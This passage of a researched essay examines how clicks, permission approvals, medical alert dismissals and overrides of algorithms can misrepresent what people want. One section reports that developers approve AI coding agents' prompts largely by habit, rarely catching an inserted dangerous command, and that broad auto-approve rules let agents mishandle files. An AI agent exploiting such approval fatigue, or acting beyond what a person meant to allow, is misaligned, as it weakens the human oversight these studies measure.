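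The two-system model shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Its values of p and q are assumed and stay fixed even if the user is forming a habit. It also treats the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a reasonable normative assumption.

### Hurried choices in the laboratory

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an algorithm trained on quick choices learns something different from one trained on considered choices. It studied favoritism toward one's own group, which tends to be stronger in snap judgments.

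Participants chose four movies from a list of 42 and received a link to watch one of them. Each movie came with a real review, but the researchers randomly assigned the reviewer a name that suggested a race and gender. Half the participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The other half had five minutes, were warned that this wasn't much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Since the names were random, any preference for reviewers of the participant's own race or gender couldn't be due to the movies themselves.

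In the first experiment, with 981 people, rushed participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if its reviewer belonged to their own group. Among unhurried participants, the difference was about 1 point (0.9 in the regression table, 1.4 in the text). For comparison, people chose about 18% of the movies recommended by members of other groups.

Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank movies for the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, while the other ranked them about 1 position higher.

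The second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Own-group favoritism was 0.5 points among rushed participants and 0.8 among unhurried ones, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithms again ranked the participants' own group higher, by 3.3 positions after training on rushed choices and 1.9 after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many noisy choices, which can reveal a weak pattern, and that ranking can turn small differences in predicted clicks into large differences in position.

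That explains how an algorithm can show a bias that is hard to detect in the choices themselves, but not why the rushed data produced the more biased algorithm when the rushed participants weren't measurably more biased. The researchers trained only one algorithm per condition, so chance differences between the two sets of choices may be responsible.

A third experiment, with 757 white men, tested the effect of the ranking. All were rushed, but some saw the movies in random order and others in the order chosen by the algorithm trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. The algorithm placed own-group recommendations about 8 positions higher, which increased own-group favoritism in people's choices by 3.5 points. A system that learned from those choices would be learning partly from its own ranking.

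So only one of the two experiments gives evidence that haste increases bias in people's choices. Five minutes may also be enough time to choose four movies without rushing. Agan (2025) registered a follow-up under the same title, with two experiments of 1,600 white men each. The rushed participants get five minutes in one and one minute in the other, because the researchers don't know how little time it takes to make people choose automatically. They designed the study to detect a difference of 2.1 points between rushed and unhurried participants, the same size as in the first experiment, so it could miss a smaller effect. They planned to run it in July 2025, but as of March 2026 the registry still listed it as in development, and no results appear to be public.

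### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues also examined the algorithms behind Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. They expected more bias in News Feed, because people react to posts quickly but think harder about whom to add as a friend. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more about friend suggestions on all nine measures, but the overall difference was a modest 0.22 standard deviations.

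In the main audit, 662 US Facebook users shared their screens over Zoom in 2020. Research assistants recorded the apparent race of each person whose post was among the first 60, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see the post. The assistants also went through the first 60 friend suggestions for 436 of the participants.

News Feed placed posts by people of a participant's own race 1.19 positions higher than other posts the participant rated equally. That is small in a list of 60, but about the same as the effect of a 0.7 standard deviation increase in how much participants wanted to see a post. In People You May Know, Agan and colleagues detected no own-group advantage and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 positions.

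They repeated the audit with about 200 people in India, using religion instead of race. News Feed placed posts by people of the participant's own religion 1.11 positions higher. They again detected no bias in the friend suggestions, although with the smaller sample they couldn't rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 positions.

The contrast fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought users put into the behavior that supplies the data. Facebook doesn't disclose how either one works, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate automatic behavior. People You May Know might, for instance, rely heavily on mutual friends. Suggested friends of another race had slightly more mutual friends with the participant than those of the same race (24.4 compared with 21.9). An algorithm that ranked people by mutual friends could therefore show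 no own-group bias even if its users clicked without thinking.

The audit also measured preferences differently for the two algorithms. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend. A person can know a colleague well without wanting to add them. Comparing items with equal ratings therefore controls for preference among posts, but only for familiarity among suggested friends.

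Alternatively, participants may have understated how much they preferred posts from their own group. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. They add that the same reluctance should have distorted the ratings of suggested friends. The first reply is fairly convincing, but the second is weaker because people have less reason to misreport whom they know than whose posts they want to see.

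News Feed might also favor people close to the user, who are often of the same race. Agan and colleagues found that the bias remained among posts from people outside the user's family, but close friends could account for some of it. The audits are good evidence that News Feed's ranking departed from what participants said they wanted, but much weaker evidence that automatic clicking was the reason.

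### From media feeds to work software

The findings about position probably carry over best. Many of the NBER's subscribers used its list for work, and being first still made a large difference. A list of suggested suppliers or documents could easily have the same effect.

Automatic continuation probably matters less in assigned work. An employee with forty invoices to pay has to stop after the fortieth, however absorbing she finds the work. Time on a task is also a weaker sign of enjoyment, since a long session may just mean a difficult invoice. But her employer usually wants the work done in less time, and software that treats speed as success will count a thoughtless Skip as an improvement.

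Required software also removes a useful warning sign. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users who foresee a bad session stay away, and a platform can notice their absence. An employee who finds that the invoice software encourages careless work has to keep using it.

People make many quick decisions in work software, as they do in a media feed. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavior recorded in high-volume settings disproportionately reflects fast, reactive responses. The same seems likely in an accounts department before a deadline, although the evidence above comes from movies and social media.

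Agan and colleagues propose estimating how much automatic behavior contributes by comparing the preferences implied by quick actions with those implied by actions that take more thought. In the invoice software, clicking Skip is quick, while changing a setting to hide the checklist for a whole class of invoices takes more thought. Suppose the log-odds in favor of skipping are 2.2 for the quick action and 1.2 for the slower one. If habit affects the quick action twice as strongly, it contributes 2 to the first figure and 1 to the second, which leaves a real preference for skipping of 0.2. If habit affects the quick action only one and a half times as strongly, it contributes 3 and 2, which leaves −0.8, meaning the employee would rather have the checklist. The method therefore needs a good estimate of how automatic each action is, and the surveys that Agan and colleagues suggest for this rely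 on people's reports about their own behavior.

One advantage of work over a media feed is that someone can often check the results. A company can verify that a payment went to the right bank account, but there is no correct answer to which movie a person should watch. The company could compare errors on invoices where the employee used the checklist with errors on similar invoices where she skipped it. A low error rate wouldn't prove that she endorses skipping, and serious errors may be too rare to show up for months. But the comparison would give her information that she needs to decide whether to skip the checklist and that her clicks can't provide.

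## Approving prompts and dismissing alerts

A person's answer to a permission prompt or a warning is evidence of what they want only if they would have answered differently had they wanted something else. This is true even though the answer seems to be clearer evidence than a click in a list, since the person responds to a single question and there are no other results they might have missed.

Suppose the assistant in the invoice software prepares payments to a new supplier, and the employee has to approve each one. How much a yes should count depends on a ratio:

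Strength of a yes = P(yes if she would endorse the payment) / P(yes if she would not)

If she reads the requests, she might approve 98% of the payments she would endorse and 49% of those she wouldn't, because some problems are hard to spot. Each yes then doubles the odds that she endorses payments like this one. If she has stopped reading, the figures might be 98% and 95%, so each yes raises the odds by only about 3%. After ten approvals, a system that assumes she is reading multiplies the odds by 1,024. If she isn't reading, the correct multiplier is about 1.4, and even that is too high if one habit produced all ten answers.

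### The catheter alerts

Hospitals have some of the best records of people answering the same question repeatedly. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 66,049 alerts shown to 1,152 physicians at a hospital campus in Singapore between March 2017 and December 2018. The alert appeared when a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time, which raises the risk of infection. The physician could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert. The hospital had just introduced the alert, so the log covers each physician's responses from the first one.

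Physicians dismissed 91.2% of the alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts within three seconds and about 13% within one. Their average time to handle an alert fell from 5.90 seconds at the first exposure to 2.43 at the sixtieth. Interns and senior specialists had similar response times.

To estimate how strong each physician's habit was, Wang and colleagues used a formula that updates a number, H, after every alert:

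new H = H + a × (action − H)

The action is 1 if the physician dismisses the alert and 0 if they do anything else. The learning rate, a, sets how quickly the habit forms. H starts at 0, because nobody had seen this alert before, and can't go above 1. If a is 0.05, the first dismissal raises H to 0.05 and the second raises it to 0.0975. Each dismissal closes a twentieth of the remaining gap, so after n dismissals in a row:

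H = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

H passes 0.5 after 14 alerts and 0.9 after 45. The physicians saw about 57 alerts each on average, so a typical physician who dismissed every one would have finished with a very strong habit by this measure.

When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a physician would dismiss the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on the learning rate. The analysis compared each physician with themselves at other times, so the result doesn't just reflect some physicians dismissing more alerts than others.

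The formula calculates H entirely from past dismissals and doesn't measure attention, so H can't show that habit caused most of the dismissals. A physician who read all 45 alerts and disagreed with each one would have the same H as a physician who dismissed all 45 without reading them. Comparing physicians with themselves over time doesn't solve this, because people can change their minds. Someone who decides after 20 alerts that the warning is useless on their ward will dismiss more of them after that, which will raise H.

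The design of the alert also inflated the count. If a physician ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it, the alert stopped appearing for that patient. If they dismissed it, it came back every time they opened the patient's record. Suppose that for nine patients out of ten, the physician answers the first alert properly. The tenth patient's physician has good reason to keep the catheter but never enters it, and dismisses the alert 35 times, about as many alerts as each patient in the study triggered. Physicians would then have dismissed 35 of 44 alerts, or 80%, all for one patient. The repeated dismissals would also raise H, even if they all followed from a single decision. Wang and colleagues adjusted for how many alerts each physician received about each patient, which probably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

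A simpler measure, the physician's past rate of dismissal, gave similar results, so the formula may capture little more than the tendency of people who have dismissed alerts to keep dismissing them. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that habit caused the dismissals. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar formula on toothbrushing, with separate rates for gaining and losing a habit. The formula predicted brushing better than the frequency of past brushing did in the larger of two studies, but not in the smaller one.

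### Are quick dismissals careless?

In *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017) argued that doctors who get too many alerts start dismissing them out of habit. They objected to the usual practice of treating a high dismissal rate as a sign that an alert is irrelevant, because it assumes that doctors read the alert and judged it. Some of the same researchers had followed doctors on ward rounds and seen that they rarely read the alerts.

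Doctors describe dismissing alerts in much the same way. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and one called the process "so mindless." Some had broken the habit after making a mistake or moving to a new role, but it gradually returned. The doctors also said that some alerts they closed quickly had still been useful, because a glance was enough to remind them of something.

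That may explain part of the speedup in Singapore. The catheter alert gave the same guideline every time, so a physician had to read it properly only once. After that, the physician could recognize it in a moment and might already know whether the patient still needed the catheter. A physician who dismissed the alert in under a second could not have reread it, but may have been acting on an earlier decision.

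An experiment with 127 university students also found that faster responses weren't necessarily worse. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had the students enter prescriptions for fictional patients. In the first round, some students got an alert on 10% of their orders and others on 80%. In the second round, everyone got the same alerts. Students who had seen few alerts in the first round spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each one, compared with 10.2 seconds for those who had seen many, but both groups responded correctly about 86% of the time.

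The students were, however, much more likely to be right when the correct response was to continue with the order than when it was to cancel it. Continuing got the task done, and nobody told them when they were wrong. They also had little medical knowledge and no real patients, so the experiment can't show how accurate busy doctors are when they respond in two seconds. It does suggest that speed alone is a weak reason to ignore a response.

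### When dismissal is the right answer

Other researchers have reviewed patients' records to judge whether doctors were right to dismiss an alert. This is a rough substitute for asking what the doctors would endorse. It assumes that a doctor with time to think would heed the warnings that matter for the patient and dismiss the rest.

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescription alerts. The share of dismissals that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Doctors often explained dismissals by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

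Some of the spread is due to how researchers choose cases. The 29.4% figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which examined 300 dismissed warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The researchers took 200 of them from the clinicians who dismissed warnings most often, so the figure probably makes clinicians in general look worse than they were.

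Sometimes an alert appears to the wrong people. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify the medications of patients being admitted to the hospital, which also appeared by accident when outpatient staff opened a record. Outpatient staff who close it without reading it have done nothing wrong, but software that learns from the dismissal might infer that they don't care about medication lists.

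A study from an emergency department in Seoul shows how automatic dismissal can look like good judgment. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 medication alerts. The reviewers considered only 28 of the alerts relevant to the patient, but judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Because the other 354 alerts were irrelevant, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 93% of the time. The 28 relevant alerts are a better test of judgment, and the doctors responded appropriately to 13 of them.

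The Seoul log was also a poor record of what doctors had decided. It listed 200 alerts as dismissed and the other 182 as followed by a changed order. But many doctors who appeared to have followed an alert had entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. When Park and colleagues counted these cases as dismissals, the total rose to 355. In the original log, 7% of the dismissed alerts and 7.7% of the apparently accepted ones had been relevant, so a doctor's response gave almost no indication of whether the alert was worth heeding.

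These figures have limits. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often dismissed, so alerts in general may be more relevant. Their reviewers also agreed only modestly on whether responses were appropriate. A reviewer can judge a dismissal justified without knowing the doctor's reason, since the doctor may have dismissed an irrelevant alert without reading it.

Asking people why they dismissed an alert helps a little. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,243 alerts recommending treatment for high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors had to accept the alert, postpone it or give a reason for dismissing it. They dismissed 59.6%, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient first. These are sensible reasons to wait and don't imply that the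 doctor disagreed with the advice. Some reasons were less informative, such as one that consisted only of the letter "x."

Accepting an alert didn't always show what a doctor wanted either. The software had already ticked an order for a blood test, and doctors went on to sign only about a third of the orders they accepted. In at least four cases, a doctor appears to have signed a drug order by mistake, and the patient pointed it out. A system that learned from the first click would have misread many doctors who accepted the orders as well as many who dismissed the alert.

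The alerts also influenced doctors who had dismissed them. In a study that Samal and colleagues ran as part of a randomized trial, doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendation in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors who didn't see them. Doctors placed many of those orders outside the alert window. The alert was working even though doctors usually closed it, and the hospital would have lost that benefit by removing it.

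### Approving a coding agent's actions

AI coding agents similarly ask software developers for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for larger tasks.

The contrast suggests that people give plans more thought, though the two percentages alone can't show that anyone has stopped reading commands. A plan appears less often and describes a choice that a developer is likely to care about, while a single command may be hard to interpret and look much like the last fifty. But most commands are safe and routine, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and rejecting a plan may be an ordinary way to ask for changes.

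A better test includes a prompt that people should reject. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did nothing harmful. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

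These results allow an estimate of how strongly an approval indicates that a command is safe. The testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. If they approved ordinary commands as often as Claude Code's users do, an approval would raise the odds that a command was safe by only about 12%. After 50 prompts, it would raise them by about 2%. A rejection would be much more informative, since people would reject dangerous commands about four and a half times as often as ordinary ones. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from different groups of people.

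The testers were also not working on their own projects. Developers who could lose a month of their own work might read more carefully, though they might also be in more of a hurry. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. The setting is less likely to explain the drop within sessions, because it stayed the same. That drop could still be partly misleading if testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach fifty prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

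Anthropic had a reason to present manual approval as unreliable, because the post announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default. The post reported that this check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The numbers may still be right, but the company chose the test and the comparison.

Independent surveys suggest that people read some requests much less closely than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So a system can't assume that someone who reviews code carefully also reads prompts carefully.

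Approving without reading can also be a considered choice. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than other users, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have decided that watching the work and stepping in makes more sense than answering every question. If so, they endorse the arrangement but haven't formed a view on most of the individual actions.

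Salerno and colleagues, who warned against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, also asked practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered those questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had almost entirely stopped reviewing requests when work was due in three hours.

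About three-quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at the agent's requests to write or delete something or gain more control over the computer, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Approval of an unusual deletion is therefore probably better evidence of a person's preferences than approval of the hundredth request to read a file, but a system that only counts approvals gives both the same weight.

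The study relies on volunteers' self-reports, so it can't show how many approvals were automatic. But even if only a moderate share come from fatigue and deadlines, a long run of approvals can make a system far too confident.

### Turning one click into a rule

Many agents let developers turn off approval prompts for certain commands. Next to the button that approves an action once, there may be another labeled "don't ask again." Clicking it saves a rule that automatically allows any later command that matches.

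The rule can cover far more than the developer intended. Suppose she is testing a small, harmless Python program and saves a rule that allows any command starting with "python." That rule also allows Python programs that delete files or send data to another computer, and it will still apply next month, when she may be working with customer records. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that even a single approval can cover more than it seems to, because a short, routine-looking command may run a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

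According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, by June 2026, written a rule that allowed some commands automatically. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules like the Python rule, which are nearly as broad. In addition, 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for this type of command or used a mode that skips permission checks.

Someone who clicks "don't ask again" clearly wants fewer interruptions, but may not want every future action that the rule allows. Similarly, the employee who skips the checklist may want to save time on each payment without wanting the company to stop checking bank accounts. If the system records only that she trusts the action, it treats a preference about the prompt as a preference about the action.

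The rule also stops new evidence from being collected. While the prompts continue, the developer might notice a bad command and refuse it. After she saves the rule, she is no longer asked, so the log can't record a refusal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent designs, notes that such options reduce fatigue but quietly widen what the user is trusting.

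*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. Some users therefore got results they plainly didn't want from a permission they had given. These figures don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report the times when nothing goes wrong.

Some products limit what a single approval covers. Salerno and colleagues note that two other coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, separate approval of one action from approval for a whole session or longer. Anthropic's automated mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, including the Python rule, and checks the commands they would have allowed. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again if the user switches to another mode.

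People could also write their rules in advance, away from the pressure of the work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that people who wrote their own rules blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond their request than either people who approved each action separately or an automated reviewer. They had set most of their rules to "ask," which postponed the decision until the agent was working, and when prompted, they approved most of the actions that went too far.

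## Overrides: knowledge, hidden costs or habit

Overriding a recommendation usually takes more effort than dismissing an alert, because the person has to replace it with their own decision. That makes an override more likely to be deliberate, but a system still needs to identify the reason for it.

Suppose the invoice software begins to recommend when to pay each supplier. For one invoice it recommends the due date, which keeps the money in the company's account for as long as possible. The employee changes the date to today. She could have four kinds of reason:

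| Reason | In this case | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| She knows something the software doesn't | The supplier has threatened to stop deliveries over slow payment | Learn about the threat, and recommend early payment while it lasts |
| She bears a cost the software ignores | The supplier phones her every day until the money arrives | Add that cost to its calculation and see whether the recommendation changes |
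| She acts from habit or bias | She has paid this supplier on Thursdays for six years | Keep recommending the due date and show her what paying early costs |
| She makes a slip | She clicked the wrong date | Ignore the change and make it easy to undo |

The software should not simply learn to pay the supplier early in any of these cases. But the log usually contains only the new date, so the software needs other evidence to identify the reason for the change.

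### Slips and hidden costs

Slips are probably the easiest to find, because people often reverse them. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals look for them in electronic orders for drugs and tests. If a clinician places an order, cancels it within minutes and re-enters it with one detail changed, the first order was probably a mistake. The changed detail, such as the patient or the dose, shows what kind of mistake it was. At one large health system in 2018, clinicians canceled 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within half an hour, and quickly re-entered about a third of those with a change.

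The researchers phone clinicians soon afterward to check whether the first order was a mistake. An earlier study they cite found that 66% of drug orders canceled within 45 minutes were errors. A learning system could therefore reasonably discard an action that someone quickly corrects and learn from the correction instead, but it would still miss slips that nobody noticed.

Hidden costs are harder to recognize because avoiding them can look like laziness. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) covers five stores of a supermarket chain where an automated system advised managers on what to order and when. In data on 19,417 item-store combinations, managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones.

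Suppose the system recommends a delivery of 60 cases on Tuesday and 140 on Friday, and the staff can unpack 100 a day without overtime. A manager who moves 40 cases from Friday to Tuesday avoids the overtime. If the system counts only the cost of holding stock, it records the 40 cases held for three extra days but not the overtime saved.

How much the managers moved orders depended on features of each product, including the size of a case relative to average demand, the shelf space available and how uncertain demand was. This pattern suggests that they didn't just want easier Fridays. A manager who ordered early purely out of habit would probably have done the same for most products. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping shelves stocked, both of which the system ignored.

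To improve the system, they then used a regression to estimate how product features affected the managers' changes, and built a method that adjusts the system's advice in the same way. The method draws on an older theory in management research that experienced managers are roughly right on average but vary too much from one decision to the next. Copying their average pattern removes that variation. The method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with similar average stock levels.

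Averaging doesn't remove habits, though. Averaging the employee's payments might produce a reliable rule for paying on Thursdays. The supermarket study avoided this partly because it tied the changes to product features that plausibly affect costs, and partly because it checked the results. But the managers were apparently already aiming for something close to a more even workload, and the result doesn't show how much that was worth to the chain.

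People can also override the same kind of recommendation for different reasons. At Alibaba's warehouses in China, an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they used a smaller box. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) explains that the algorithm ignored that some items fold or compress. More often they switched to a larger box, apparently to avoid the effort of packing the recommended one, and this took more time and material. The direction of the override was therefore a clue to its reason.

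Van Mieghem and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, so that the algorithm could adjust its instructions in advance. In a randomized experiment, this reduced switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% among targeted packages and cut their packing time by 4.5%. Accommodating the workers' convenience saved time because changing boxes partway through was slow. A company that cared more about saving cardboard than saving time might have judged the new algorithm differently.

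### When overrides raise profits

Profit is a more direct test of whether overrides contain useful knowledge, at least from the company's point of view. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products in their growth stage. The losses came from mature and declining products.

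A likely explanation is that the tool has little sales history for a newer product, while a merchant may know, for instance, that more cars needing the part are reaching the age when it fails. For a part with ten years of steady sales, the tool probably already has most of the relevant information. A system that judged all overrides by their average effect would ignore merchants on newer products, where their overrides were most useful.

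*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a more favorable result from a later experiment at a US car-parts chain. The experiment compared full automation with letting merchants adjust the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Across 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the adjustments raised profits by 4.92% on average.

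One possible reason for the difference is that the merchants in the first experiment overruled the tool's decisions, while those in the second supplied information and left the final calculation to the algorithm. That would favor asking people what they know instead of copying what they do. But neither experiment compared the two arrangements, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

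The gains in the second experiment were very uneven. According to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, about two-thirds of the net gain came from the tenth of products that had earned the most gross margin in the previous year. The top fifth supplied nearly all of it, and adjustments to some low-margin products reduced profits. Yet among established products, merchants adjusted 79% of low-margin products and 82% of high-margin ones. How often people override is therefore a poor guide to how much their overrides help.

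The appendix also shows why a merchant can know something useful and still make a forecast worse. Let e be the forecast's error and a the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is:

var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2 cov(e, a)

The covariance, cov(e, a), is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But adjustments also add variation of their own, var(a). If they don't change the average error much, they improve accuracy only when:

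cov(e, a) < −½ var(a)

For example, if a forecast is 10 units too high, cutting it by 15 improves it, leaving it 5 too low. Cutting it by 25 makes it worse, leaving it 15 too low, even though the merchant was right about the direction. In the experiment, var(a) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the adjustments reduced the variance by about 1,768. For products from large suppliers, however, adjustments raised profits without a statistically clear improvement in the forecasts.

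Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, ran even larger experiments. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm that sets a weekly discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can replace the algorithm's discount with a deeper one, but they must use the same discount in every country.

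For the first experiment, the company ranked the managers' price changes by their predicted effect on profit margins and took the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products. For 15 days it blocked a random selection of these changes without telling the managers. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked changes regardless of their ranking. These were the effects on products whose prices managers had tried to change:

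| Changes blocked | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse-ranked half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all changes | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: worse-ranked half | −21% | +10% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: better-ranked half | −51% | −32% |

The managers' better-ranked changes clearly helped, since blocking them cut profit by about a third. Blocking the worse-ranked changes more than tripled profit in one experiment but had no clear effect in the other. Percentages can be misleading here because baseline profit was small in the first experiment, where part of the sample lost money at the managers' prices.

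Huelden and colleagues suggest using the ranking to decide which changes to block. This would take little extra work, since Zalando already makes the predictions. The predictions can't directly account for a trend that only the manager has noticed, but they still separated the more profitable changes from the less profitable ones.

Two weeks of profit is a narrow measure, though. Managers sometimes discount products to clear excess stock, and boots that don't sell in winter may need a steeper discount in spring, after the experiment has ended. Kesavan and colleagues addressed a similar concern by recalculating their results with different inventory costs and without profits from leftover stock, and the adjustments still raised profits.

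### Learning from results

Copying every override would have preserved the merchants' losses on mature car parts, while ignoring them all would have discarded what the merchants knew about growing products. A system would do better to learn only from the overrides that improved results. To identify them, it needs a trustworthy measure of results and an estimate of what would have happened if the recommendation had stood.

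The measure has to include the problems people were trying to avoid. If the invoice software counts only interest and late fees, it will treat early payment as a mistake even when paying early saves the employee a week of phone calls. Even if the measure includes those calls, a good result wouldn't prove that she endorses paying early.

Estimating what would have happened without an override is difficult because people choose which cases to override. Suppose the employee changes the payment date on 100 of 1,000 invoices, mostly for difficult suppliers, and 10% of those 100 lead to disputes. If 20% would have led to disputes on the recommended date, she has halved the number. But the log doesn't include that 20% figure, and her overrides look harmful when compared with the other 900 invoices, of which only 2% led to disputes.

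Zalando's managers were selective too, choosing products where they saw room for improvement. Their changes applied to about 7% of daily prices, which accounted for 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. However, these products may have been unusual before managers changed their prices. The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning products to groups before managers proposed changes, then applying the changes in only one group. The company could therefore compare products that managers wanted to change, with and without the changes.

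Randomly blocking overrides isn't always acceptable. A company can't pay an invoice that an employee has flagged as fraudulent to find out whether the employee was right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced a similar problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studies bail judges in a US city who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a new offense if released.

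The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. An office that distributes invoices at random could similarly use the invoices of employees who rarely override recommendations to estimate what happens when a recommendation stands.

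The algorithm would have done better than 90% of the judges and worse than the other 10%. Both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the records, so counting overrides couldn't have distinguished the two groups. They seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on factors such as mental health and financial resources, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

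People may not know when their own information is worth acting on. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which participants predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to give its advice the same weight whether or not they had valuable information of their own, so they deferred too much when they did and too little when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. A similar explanation in the invoice software could also make overrides easier to interpret, because an employee who can see that the software already counts late fees is less likely to change a date because of them.

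Some companies may prefer to limit overrides. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Business Insider report, describes Amazon warehouse managers who kept bypassing software that recommends where to assign workers. Some managers thought warehouse conditions changed too quickly for the algorithm. According to internal Amazon documents, manual changes and old habits were to blame, and the company couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. Amazon disputed the report's premise, saying that it was testing the software at a few sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

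The argument about measurement is partly right, because a recommendation that nobody follows produces no results to examine. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it couldn't see how the managers' choices would have turned out. Enforcing a random share of the recommendations would provide evidence about both.

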